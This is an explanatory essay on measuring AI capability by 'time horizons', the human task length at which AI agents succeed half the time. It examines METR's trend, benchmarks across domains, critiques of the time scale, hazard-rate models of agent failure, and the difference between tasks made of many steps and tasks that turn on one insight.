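METR's published trend holds up well after this correction. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their second fit, a in the equation above, to match METR's chart. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, and METR's horizons were closer to them than to the corrected horizons. METR's chart therefore measures the ability of AI models on its suite well, but its labels in minutes are not quite right in the flat range.

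The relationship may not stay linear beyond 30 hours, where the data ended. Difficulty could level off or climb sharply for week-long tasks, and a straight-line fit would not reveal either.

### Contest problems and long videos

In its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR used nine existing benchmarks to see whether the time horizon made sense outside its own suite. Where it had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it measured how much the odds of failure rise when the time a human needs doubles. On METR's suite, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8. METR considered a factor below 1.28 too low for a horizon to be meaningful and left out any benchmark on which more than half of the AI models fell below it.

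The link between human completion time and difficulty for AI was even stronger on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the hard contest problems are harder in ways other than length. If so, time predicts difficulty well there partly because it rises with something else that makes the problems hard.

Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, was at the other extreme. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Each doubling of video length multiplied its odds of failure by only about 1.15. METR extrapolated that its success rate would not drop below 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes (almost 17 hours) long.

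Video length is a poor substitute for human completion time, since a person with a video player can skip to the relevant part. METR therefore also looked at CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark's 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR attributes this to the question staying about the same length, so that a longer video does not add steps to the task. Human completion times might still predict success better, but METR could not find any measurements of them.

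Price was no better as a substitute for human completion time. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with their real prices, and o1 did not do significantly worse on the higher-priced ones. These jobs resemble METR's software tasks, so the result suggests that not every measure related to human effort predicts AI success.

The link can also weaken as AI models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, human completion time seemed to predict which questions the weaker GPT-4 Turbo got wrong, but not which ones Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong. An AI model that gets nearly everything right has few failures to predict, and some of those may come from errors in the answer key. The questions also cover a narrow range of human completion times, which makes any link harder to detect.

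Even where task length predicts success within each domain, tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty between domains. METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for agents that operate a computer through its screen or web pages. An AI model could therefore be as likely to fail a 2-minute task in a web browser as a programming task of over an hour. The computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others, but Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

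### Office tasks that people find quick

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests AI agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and old reports while new emails arrive. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Agents can earn partial credit, and a task counts as hard for agents if five AI models average less than 30% of the available credit.

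| Human completion time | Share of tasks that are hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Longer tasks were more often hard for the agents, as they should be if human completion time measures difficulty. But short tasks were seldom easy. The agents earned more than 70% of the credit on only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes.

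The result for short tasks depends on very little data. For a benchmark of 108 tasks, the published percentages work out to nine tasks under 30 minutes, of which four were hard for agents, four were intermediate and one was easy. Four in nine is consistent with a true share of hard tasks, in a larger collection, anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

The explanation in *OSWORLD 2.0* is still plausible. In one task, a pop-up window keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent sees only occasional screenshots, so the window has moved by the time it clicks. People can also watch an edited video to check that it looks right, which agents working from still images cannot do reliably. Neither closing the window nor checking the video adds much to the time a person needs.

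Human completion time did predict whether agents finished the whole task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No AI model completed more than 10% of the tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Because completion rates were low even on the short tasks, a 50% horizon would be shorter than most or all of the tasks in the benchmark.

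A comparison with the first OSWorld benchmark, whose median task takes about two minutes, also supports a link between task length and difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of the old benchmark and 20.6% on the new one. The new tasks are about 48 times as long, so the odds of failure rose by a factor of about 1.7 for each doubling of task length, close to the 1.8 on METR's software tasks. The agreement may be partly luck, because the new tasks also include difficulties that the old ones lacked, and developers have had longer to work on the old ones.

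### Economic tasks and AI research

METR's suite is mostly software, so a broader sample of jobs is a harder test of whether longer tasks are more difficult for AI. In 2026, Matthias Mertens and colleagues published preliminary findings from thousands of evaluations in which workers judged AI on tasks from the labour market. According to Nguyen and Fithian, they found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An employer can't assume from such data that AI will take over the short tasks in a job before the long ones.

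Work inside an AI company gives a mixed answer. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by estimated human time:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
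| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of failure were about 1.6 times as high in the longer band in October and twice as high in March. Both are close to METR's 1.8, although the tasks came from everyday work and OpenAI only estimated the human times.

But the type of task mattered much more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves AI models to users. At October's rate, length alone would explain this gap only if the coding tasks took people about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks.

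OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of the time horizon on real research work. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint and fitting a logistic curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and researchers may have given agents different work by October.

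The slow growth at 80% is consistent with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the gap between horizons on METR's tasks and on real research is widening, no fixed factor can convert one into the other.

### Messy tasks and matters of judgment

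Real work also tends to be messier than test tasks. The tasks used by Kwa and colleagues are scored automatically and don't involve working with other people. The researchers also noted that few of the tasks limit resources and that the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. They defined 16 factors based on such differences and used them to score the messiness of every task that takes people at least a minute.

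Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no AI model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because the messier half is more realistic.

The 30% figure doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from messiness. It leaves out the seconds-long tasks, which are easiest for AI models, and a group of tasks can have a low success rate because many of them are long. A fair comparison would use messy and tidy tasks that take humans about the same time. The figure also predates the large gains AI models made over the following year and a half.

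Tasks that depend on judgment are a more serious problem for the time scale. On METR's evidence, a short task of this kind can be harder for AI than a far longer one with a clear goal. A researcher can draft a test of AI in much less than a week, but METR's staff rejected all the AI-designed tests at a time when the best AI models could finish some week-long software tasks.

A likely reason is how developers train AI models. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It works well in those fields because a program can check the answers, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Human completion time doesn't measure how easy a result is to check, so it misses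 a difference between tasks that strongly affects AI performance.

The same difference can make a long task easier for AI than its length suggests. Cotra notes that agents have done better than their time horizons implied on some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. A time scale would therefore probably measure difficulty better if researchers fitted separate curves for tasks with clear, checkable goals and tasks without them.

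### Objections to the time scale

#### The tasks could have been different

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis object to measuring difficulty by time. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they argue that the time a kind of task takes depends on countless details. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes seconds or hours depending on its length. They suggest that someone could build one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that take 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 passes half of each. GPT-4's "4-minute" horizon would then be arbitrary. They also ask where songwriting belongs, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

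They are right that a horizon has meaning only in relation to the tasks used to measure it. But a time scale needs only a strong tendency for longer tasks to be harder within a stated collection, and METR's suite has one. A set of tasks chosen to break that tendency would show that it isn't universal, which the results on video had already shown. Songwriting, like other open-ended work, doesn't work as an example because nobody has said how good the song has to be.

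Marcus and Davis also warned that a trend in software might not apply elsewhere. METR later compared domains and found exponential or faster growth in every one where it could estimate a trend, which partly addresses their concern. But AI models are relatively good at most of those domains, and METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work.

#### The human times are unreliable

Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from METR's chart, mainly because of how METR timed people. METR recruited baseliners largely through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful baselines per task. Witkin also thinks hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly, because only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus.

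The pay scheme probably did less harm than Witkin suggests, because a baseliner who finished early could start another paid task. Some contractors rushed for that reason.

The other complaints affect mainly the horizons, not the doubling time, which hardly changed when ErnestScribbler redid the analysis treating human times as uncertain. Witkin anticipates this reply and argues that the errors vary with task length. Specialists might be only slightly faster than baseliners on short tasks but much faster on long ones, in which case METR's chart exaggerates the rate of progress.

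Tasks that take from 1 minute to 16 hours span about ten doublings. If specialists needed only 2 hours for the 16-hour tasks, and their advantage shrank steadily to nothing at 1 minute, the range would be about seven doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become ten months. Progress would be slower but still exponential. The little evidence that exists suggests the opposite pattern, since on METR's own code the maintainers' advantage was smallest on the longest of the four issues.

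Witkin's concern about leaked answers is harder to dismiss. Of the 35 HCAST task families Witkin could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without public solutions. AI models may have seen some of these in training, which would make them look more capable than they are. On the later suite, however, leaving out the public tasks changed the results substantially only for Claude Opus 4.6.

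One reader replied to Witkin that the chart should clearly change people's minds somewhat, and that the useful question is how much. The reader suggested that critics write down specific predictions, such as how long baseliners would take if they were paid differently, so that someone can test them.

#### AI ability has no natural unit

A more basic objection applies to every measure of AI ability. Comparing the sizes of two advances requires an interval scale, on which every one-unit step represents the same amount. Hours are an interval scale for time but may not be one for ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If ability were proportional to hours, the 7-hour gain between them would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

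On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. That seems more reasonable, but it changes the meaning of the trend. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, steady growth in ability will appear as exponential growth in the horizon. The curve would partly reflect how people's times increase with difficulty.

The comparability test answers part of this objection. Nguyen and Fithian measure difficulty on a scale where a given increase in an AI model's ability changes its log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. Outside the flat range, equal ratios of human time correspond to roughly equal steps in difficulty on that scale. But the spacing depends on using a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve might fit nearly as well and keep the AI models in the same order, but change the distances between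 them. Even a perfect scale of success on METR's tasks would not measure ability in general.

Many practical questions can be answered without a scale that measures how much AI ability has changed. For example, a company can use a time horizon in hours to estimate when AI will pass half of a certain kind of 8-hour task. But time horizons alone can't support claims that AI ability has doubled or is accelerating, because those claims require such a scale.

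### What a low correlation rules out

A weak correlation between human time and AI success can have causes that have little to do with the tasks themselves, such as a narrow range of lengths. Suppose the correlation between the logarithm of human time and AI difficulty is 0.8 across tasks that range from seconds to days. Among tasks whose lengths vary only a quarter as much on the logarithmic scale, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.3.

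Errors in the human times also weaken the correlation. If half of the variation in recorded times is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.57. An AI model that passes or fails almost everything will show little correlation too. Before concluding that time does not matter in some domain, researchers should test AI models of moderate ability on tasks of widely varying length, with several human baselines per task. The video and SWE-Lancer results do not meet this standard because they are based on video length and price instead of human time.

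If the correlation is still low, a time horizon is the wrong summary for those tasks. Longer tasks would not reliably be harder for AI, and a small improvement in performance would change the time horizon greatly, as with the extrapolated 17-hour videos. METR recommends reporting the success rate instead.

Tasks may share a common order of difficulty even when the correlation with human time is low. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the same tasks may be hard for different AI models for reasons that human time does not capture, and an item-response fit can rank the tasks without using time at all. Human time can also be useless in one domain, such as questions about videos, and still predict which software tasks an AI agent will fail.

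## Many easy steps versus one hard insight

A task can take a skilled person an hour because it has many steps or because it needs an idea that is hard to find. Setting up a server from sixty written instructions might take a minute per instruction, and each instruction works only if the earlier ones did. A mathematics problem might take an hour because people try ten approaches before one works, even though the answer is only a few lines long. Both tasks have the same human completion time, but an AI system that gets better at one may get no better at the other.

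### Two tasks that take an hour

Suppose an AI system carries out each of the sixty instructions correctly 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing is 0.99^60, or about 55%. If its reliability on each instruction rises to 99.9%, that chance rises to about 94%.

For the mathematics problem, suppose that each new approach takes six minutes and has a 10% chance of working, so a person needs ten approaches on average. An AI system with equally good ideas has a 65% chance of solving the problem within ten approaches, provided that it can check whether each one works.

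| What the AI system does | Sixty steps | One insight |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 55% | 10% |
| One try, with a tenth as many slips per step | 94% | 10% |
| Ten tries, each checked | Over 99.9% | 65% |

Greater care nearly solves the sixty-step task but doesn't help with the mathematics problem, which needs better ideas. If each approach to that problem had a 20% chance of working, at least one of ten would work 89% of the time. Extra tries help with both tasks if there is a way to check the results, but ten approaches to the mathematics problem take a person one hour, while ten attempts at the server take ten hours.

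Lengthening the two tasks also affects their difficulty differently. With 120 steps at 99% reliability, the chance of finishing falls to 30%. A two-hour version of the mathematics problem might need an idea that works only 5% of the time. Ten tries would then give a 40% chance of success, but twenty tries, the average number a person would need, would give a 64% chance. So if an AI system gets more tries as tasks get longer, longer insight tasks may be hardly any harder for it, although they would take more computation.

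That calculation assumes that each try is independent, but an AI model may keep returning to the same wrong idea. GPT-5 failed some of METR's roughly two-hour tasks on every run, and more runs would probably have produced the same failures.

The spread of people's completion times can help researchers tell whether a task requires one hard insight or many easy steps. If an insight is equally likely to arrive in any minute and takes an hour on average, one person in ten will have it within about 6 minutes and one in ten will need more than 2 hours 18 minutes. On a task with sixty short steps, delays on some steps offset quick progress on others, so people who work at the same speed will mostly finish in 50 to 70 minutes. Differences in speed widen both ranges, so researchers would need several baselines per task to use this as a test, preferably from the same people across many tasks.

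### Why a thousand problems are not one long task

METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Otherwise, short problems could be turned into a long task just by scoring them together. An AI system that solves 99.9% of one-hour problems would get about 999 of the thousand right. If it had to get all of them right to pass, it would pass only 37% of the time, even though its ability would be the same.

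METR applies the same rule to a search for a few facts in ten million words of text, which many copies of an AI model could divide among themselves. Setting up the server counts as one long task if each instruction relies on the previous ones, but setting up sixty unrelated servers with one instruction each would not.

The rule excludes some collections of steps from the time scale, but it does not distinguish time spent on many steps from time spent on a hard insight. A coherent ten-hour task may contain hundreds of dependent steps, one very difficult idea, or both.

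### A half-life for AI agents

If long tasks are mostly chains of steps, an AI system's success rate should fall predictably as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of a fatal error for each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Holmes and Schmitt later tried the same assumption on Project Euler.

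Ord uses the account to explain why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

The half-life also fixes every other horizon. For a success rate q, the horizon is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours would have:

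- an 80% horizon of 39 minutes
- a 90% horizon of 18 minutes
- a 99% horizon of 1.7 minutes
- a 99.9% horizon of 10 seconds

Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about one year after they reach 50%. They would reach 99% after about four years and 99.9% after about six.

When Ord wrote, the best AI model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first, 0.25, is lower than the 0.32 that a constant hazard rate implies, but within the margin of error. Ord drew the exponential curve over METR's data for six AI models and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord did not formally compare how well the two curves fitted and called for someone to do so.

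The results for people did not fit a constant hazard rate. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate predicts 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed strong baseliners with weak ones.

### Curves that suggest a falling hazard

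In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate because of a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon and k is the shape of the curve. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. At k = 0.6, the rate drops by about a quarter every time the elapsed time doubles.

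Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, and this persuaded Ord. The better fit alone would not have, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Most models had a k near 0.6, while the value for people was 0.37. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but k hardly changed.

The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a large one far from it. These are the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours:

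| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 1.7 minutes | 39 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 seconds | 18 minutes | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | Under a tenth of a second | 6 minutes | 31% |
| METR's logistic curve, steepness 0.8 | 23 seconds | 21 minutes | 25% |

The logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve. Ord still leans slightly towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's.

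A falling hazard rate could mean that most of the risk lies near the start of a task, when an agent has to understand it and choose an approach, and that an agent that gets past this point tends to finish. Long tasks would then resemble insight problems more than chains of equally risky steps. But the same curve can also arise when no individual agent's risk falls.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates falling risk

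Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are forgiving and half are treacherous. On the forgiving ones an AI agent has 0.01 fatal failures per minute of human time, and on the treacherous ones it has 0.1. Neither rate changes at any point in a task. Someone who knows only the overall success rate at each length will see this:

| Task length | Success, forgiving tasks | Success, treacherous tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent hazard per minute |
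|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055 |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.036 |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.016 |
| 60 minutes | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.010 |

The apparent hazard rate starts at 0.055, the average of 0.01 and 0.1. By 60 minutes it has fallen to about 0.010, because nearly all of the remaining successes are on forgiving tasks. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works.

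Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, when they studied how frail people die earlier and leave a hardier group of survivors. Ord's 2025 paper raised the effect in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any logistic horizon curve with a steepness of 1 or less can come entirely from tasks with constant hazard rates. The steepness is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which meets this condition.

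The same curve can even come from tasks on which the risk rises. If tasks differ only in how risky they are overall, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 means that the true shape within a task is at least 0.6, so it could also be 1 (constant risk) or 2 (rising risk). In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate but made some tasks riskier than others. The pooled data produced a fitted shape of 0.53, which is lower than the typical value for AI models in METR's data.

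Each task adds only its final result, at one length, to the curve of success rate against human completion time. Even a more precise curve therefore can't show whether agents fail because they accumulate small mistakes, start badly or never have the idea the task requires.

### Evidence from repeated runs

Running an agent several times on each task gives more information about how much the tasks differ. If the agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, the tasks must differ a great deal, and mixing them explains more of the curve's shape. If its results vary between runs of the same task, the tasks may be much alike.

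A stricter time horizon is the task length at which an agent has an even chance of passing four times out of four. Under a constant hazard rate, four runs of a 1-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a 4-hour task of the same kind, so the stricter horizon should be a quarter of the ordinary one. If the hazard rate falls within tasks, the stricter horizon should be shorter still. Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría on METR's data, in which the stricter horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. In Zhao's framework, that corresponds to a shape parameter of about 1.6, which means the hazard rate rises within tasks.

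Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs found no good evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest AI models on METR's original suite, the estimates suggested a rising rate. This pattern was weaker on the January 2026 suite. When Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, three of the five strong models with enough data showed a rising rate. When Zhao used only tasks with baselined human times, none of ten did.

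All of these estimates also assume that the first hour of an 8-hour task is as hard as a 1-hour task of the same kind. If it isn't, a long task may be harder from the beginning, and its lower success rate doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during the task. METR's data can't show whether the assumption is true, because no task appears at two lengths.

### The same steps inside a longer task

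Zhao tested the assumption on a task where a computer can check every step. The AI model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the previous number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. Every result is between 0 and 9. Each 48-step problem starts with the same 24 steps as its 24-step version. Zhao specified the main tests before collecting the data.

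Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs per problem at each length. In the pilot, the openly available model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The model's success rate on those first 24 steps was lower in the longer version for 65 of the 100 problems, higher for 17 and the same for 18.

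| Experiment | AI model | Steps compared | Drop in success when the problem was twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 15.5 points |
| Repeat, same settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 14.0 points |
| Repeat, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 12.8 points |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 9.5 points |
| Second AI model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48 | 31.5 points |

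Qwen3-8B made most of its extra errors just before the point where the shorter problem would have ended. With the recommended settings, 1.8% of runs that were correct through step 18 failed in steps 19 to 24 when the problem ended there, compared with 13.4% when it continued.

The longer lists caused most of the drop in success. In the experiment that separated the causes, they lowered success by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3. An extra sentence in some of the instructions seemed to help slightly, which is why the total drop was 9.5 points. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the question, which is very little for a modern AI model. On gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

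A single success rate per step therefore can't describe even this simple task, because the rate depends on what surrounds the step. Long software tasks may likewise begin with more files to read and more instructions to remember, which would make them harder from the first minute, but this is unknown. Zhao tested two fairly small models on one kind of arithmetic, and neither model had to act as an agent.

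The experiments suggest that designers could easily improve test suites by building some tasks at two lengths with the same beginning and recording whether the agent is still on track at a fixed checkpoint. They also suggest that users could split a long task into shorter problems for such models, provided someone can verify each intermediate result. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to the level of the short task.

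### Simple steps over a long run

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment with a task that required no insight. The AI models had a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

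Nearly all the models, large and small, got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. Without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15.

Small gains in reliability matter a lot in tasks with many steps. If errors are independent and go uncorrected, a model that is right 98% of the time on each step has an even chance of completing 34 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of completing 69, and at 99.9%, about 690. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make AI progress seem to slow down while the length of the tasks that AI can finish is still growing exponentially.

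But the errors were not independent. Accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on, whereas people usually improve with practice. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers that the model could see. When the record had no errors, the largest models they tested this way were almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the model made afterwards. Models that continue a text in its existing style may also continue a run of mistakes.

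Models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In Zhao's experiments, however, reasoning did not stop Qwen3-8B from doing worse on longer inputs, so input length can still lower a model's performance even if its own earlier mistakes do not.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

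| AI model, 2025 | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without written reasoning | No more than 6 |

If a person needed 5 seconds per word, GPT-5's total would take about three hours and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten minutes. METR's rule would not count GPT-5's run as a three-hour task, because several people could each add up part of the list. The result shows how many routine steps a model can complete without a mistake, and a model could do this well without being able to come up with a new idea.

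Agents on realistic tasks often fail instead because they make an early error and don't correct it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and locate the first error that led to each failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. Most of the errors were wrong decisions or invented facts, and they often stayed hidden until near the end. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

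The study shows that a long run can fail because of one bad choice near the start. Making every later step more reliable would not have saved such a run, but checking the agent's beliefs against the evidence might have. The study doesn't show that the hazard rate falls, because it excluded successful runs and was designed to find the earliest error.

### Sudden solutions

Psychologists have studied how steady progress differs from sudden insight in people. In one well-known puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it. People may try to calculate forwards from the first lily, but the answer, day 59, is obvious once they think of working back one day from the end.

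Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked students to solve insight puzzles and problems from a school algebra book. Every 15 seconds, the students rated how close they felt to the answer on a scale from "cold" to "hot". In the last minute before a correct answer, the ratings rose gradually on the algebra problems but hardly rose on the insight puzzles until the answer came.

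The students were also bad at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Before starting, they ranked five problems of each kind from most to least solvable. The correlation between their rankings and their results was 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight puzzles, the latter not distinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%, and expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solved 55%.

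The insight puzzles still differed in difficulty, and how often other students had solved a puzzle predicted a student's own results well, with a correlation of 0.77. This is a reason to build a time scale by timing people and counting their successes rather than asking them how hard a task will be. Insight problems also make it harder to decide how to treat baseliners who give up. Someone who has completed 40 of 60 steps clearly needs about 20 more, but someone who has spent 40 minutes waiting for an idea may be one minute or several hours away from it.

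Later studies only partly agree with the 1987 results. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) found the sudden rise again for riddles that people solved with an "Aha!" experience. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) did not find it when 51 people watched 32 short videos of magic tricks and tried to work out how each was done. Solutions that people attributed to insight were right more often than other solutions, but their warmth ratings were no different.

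One possible reason is that the same problem can need insight from one person and only routine work from another. Metcalfe and Wiebe allowed for this by proposing to define insight by the pattern of a person's ratings instead of by the puzzle, and they suggested that insight might vary with skill. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, likewise treated the feeling of insight as a matter of degree and measured it on many types of puzzle, including some that supposedly need no insight.

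### Creativity and execution in mathematics

AI systems can also use routine work to solve a problem that people need insight to solve. In 2025, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* compared that year's olympiad problems with the solutions that AI systems had found. People could solve the first problem with a single insight, but the AI systems struggled with its geometry and used a great deal of algebra. The second problem required long, laborious work from both people and the AI systems.

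Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes a similar pattern in math contests for school students. The best human contestants look for shortcuts because they have little time, while the AI models of 2025 did long calculations. A shortcut that saves a person 20 minutes may make little difference to a model that writes out the calculation in seconds.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, makes the distinction part of its difficulty ratings. Each problem has three:

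- background, from 1 for school mathematics to 5 for research level
- creativity, the estimated hours an expert would need to find the key ideas
- execution, the estimated hours to work out the answer once the expert has the ideas, including any time spent on writing a program

Added together, the creativity and execution ratings roughly estimate how long a person who already has the background would take. A problem rated at 1 hour of creativity and 5 of execution has the same total as one rated at 5 and 1, but the separate ratings show the difference. An AI model that writes programs quickly might solve the first problem easily and have almost no advantage on the second. However, the hours are judgements, and the psychological evidence suggests that people are especially bad at predicting how long an insight will take.

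Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* shows why a single score can mislead. Epoch AI found that Google's model set records on FrontierMath, scoring 29% on the main set of problems and 10% on the hardest tier. It attributed these scores to deep background knowledge and precise calculation. It did not see the model solve the olympiad problems that need more creativity or more intricate proofs, although these require much less background. AI models have improved greatly at mathematics since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now. But it shows that a model can improve at one component of difficulty before another.

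### Horizons without written reasoning

A more direct way to see how much an AI model depends on taking many steps is to forbid them. Current models normally write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed when instructed to begin with the final answer and not to plan or check anything.

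The test drew on 37 benchmarks with known or estimated human times, including mathematics, logic puzzles and questions about computer code. On most of them, the answer was a single token. Astra's 50% horizon under these conditions was between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's was about 3 minutes on much the same tasks.

With written reasoning and tools, Astra can finish some software tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week, which is 60 to 160 times as long as the figure of 15 to 40 minutes. The two figures come from different tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but differences between the tasks alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A time horizon therefore depends on both the AI model and how much work it may do before answering.

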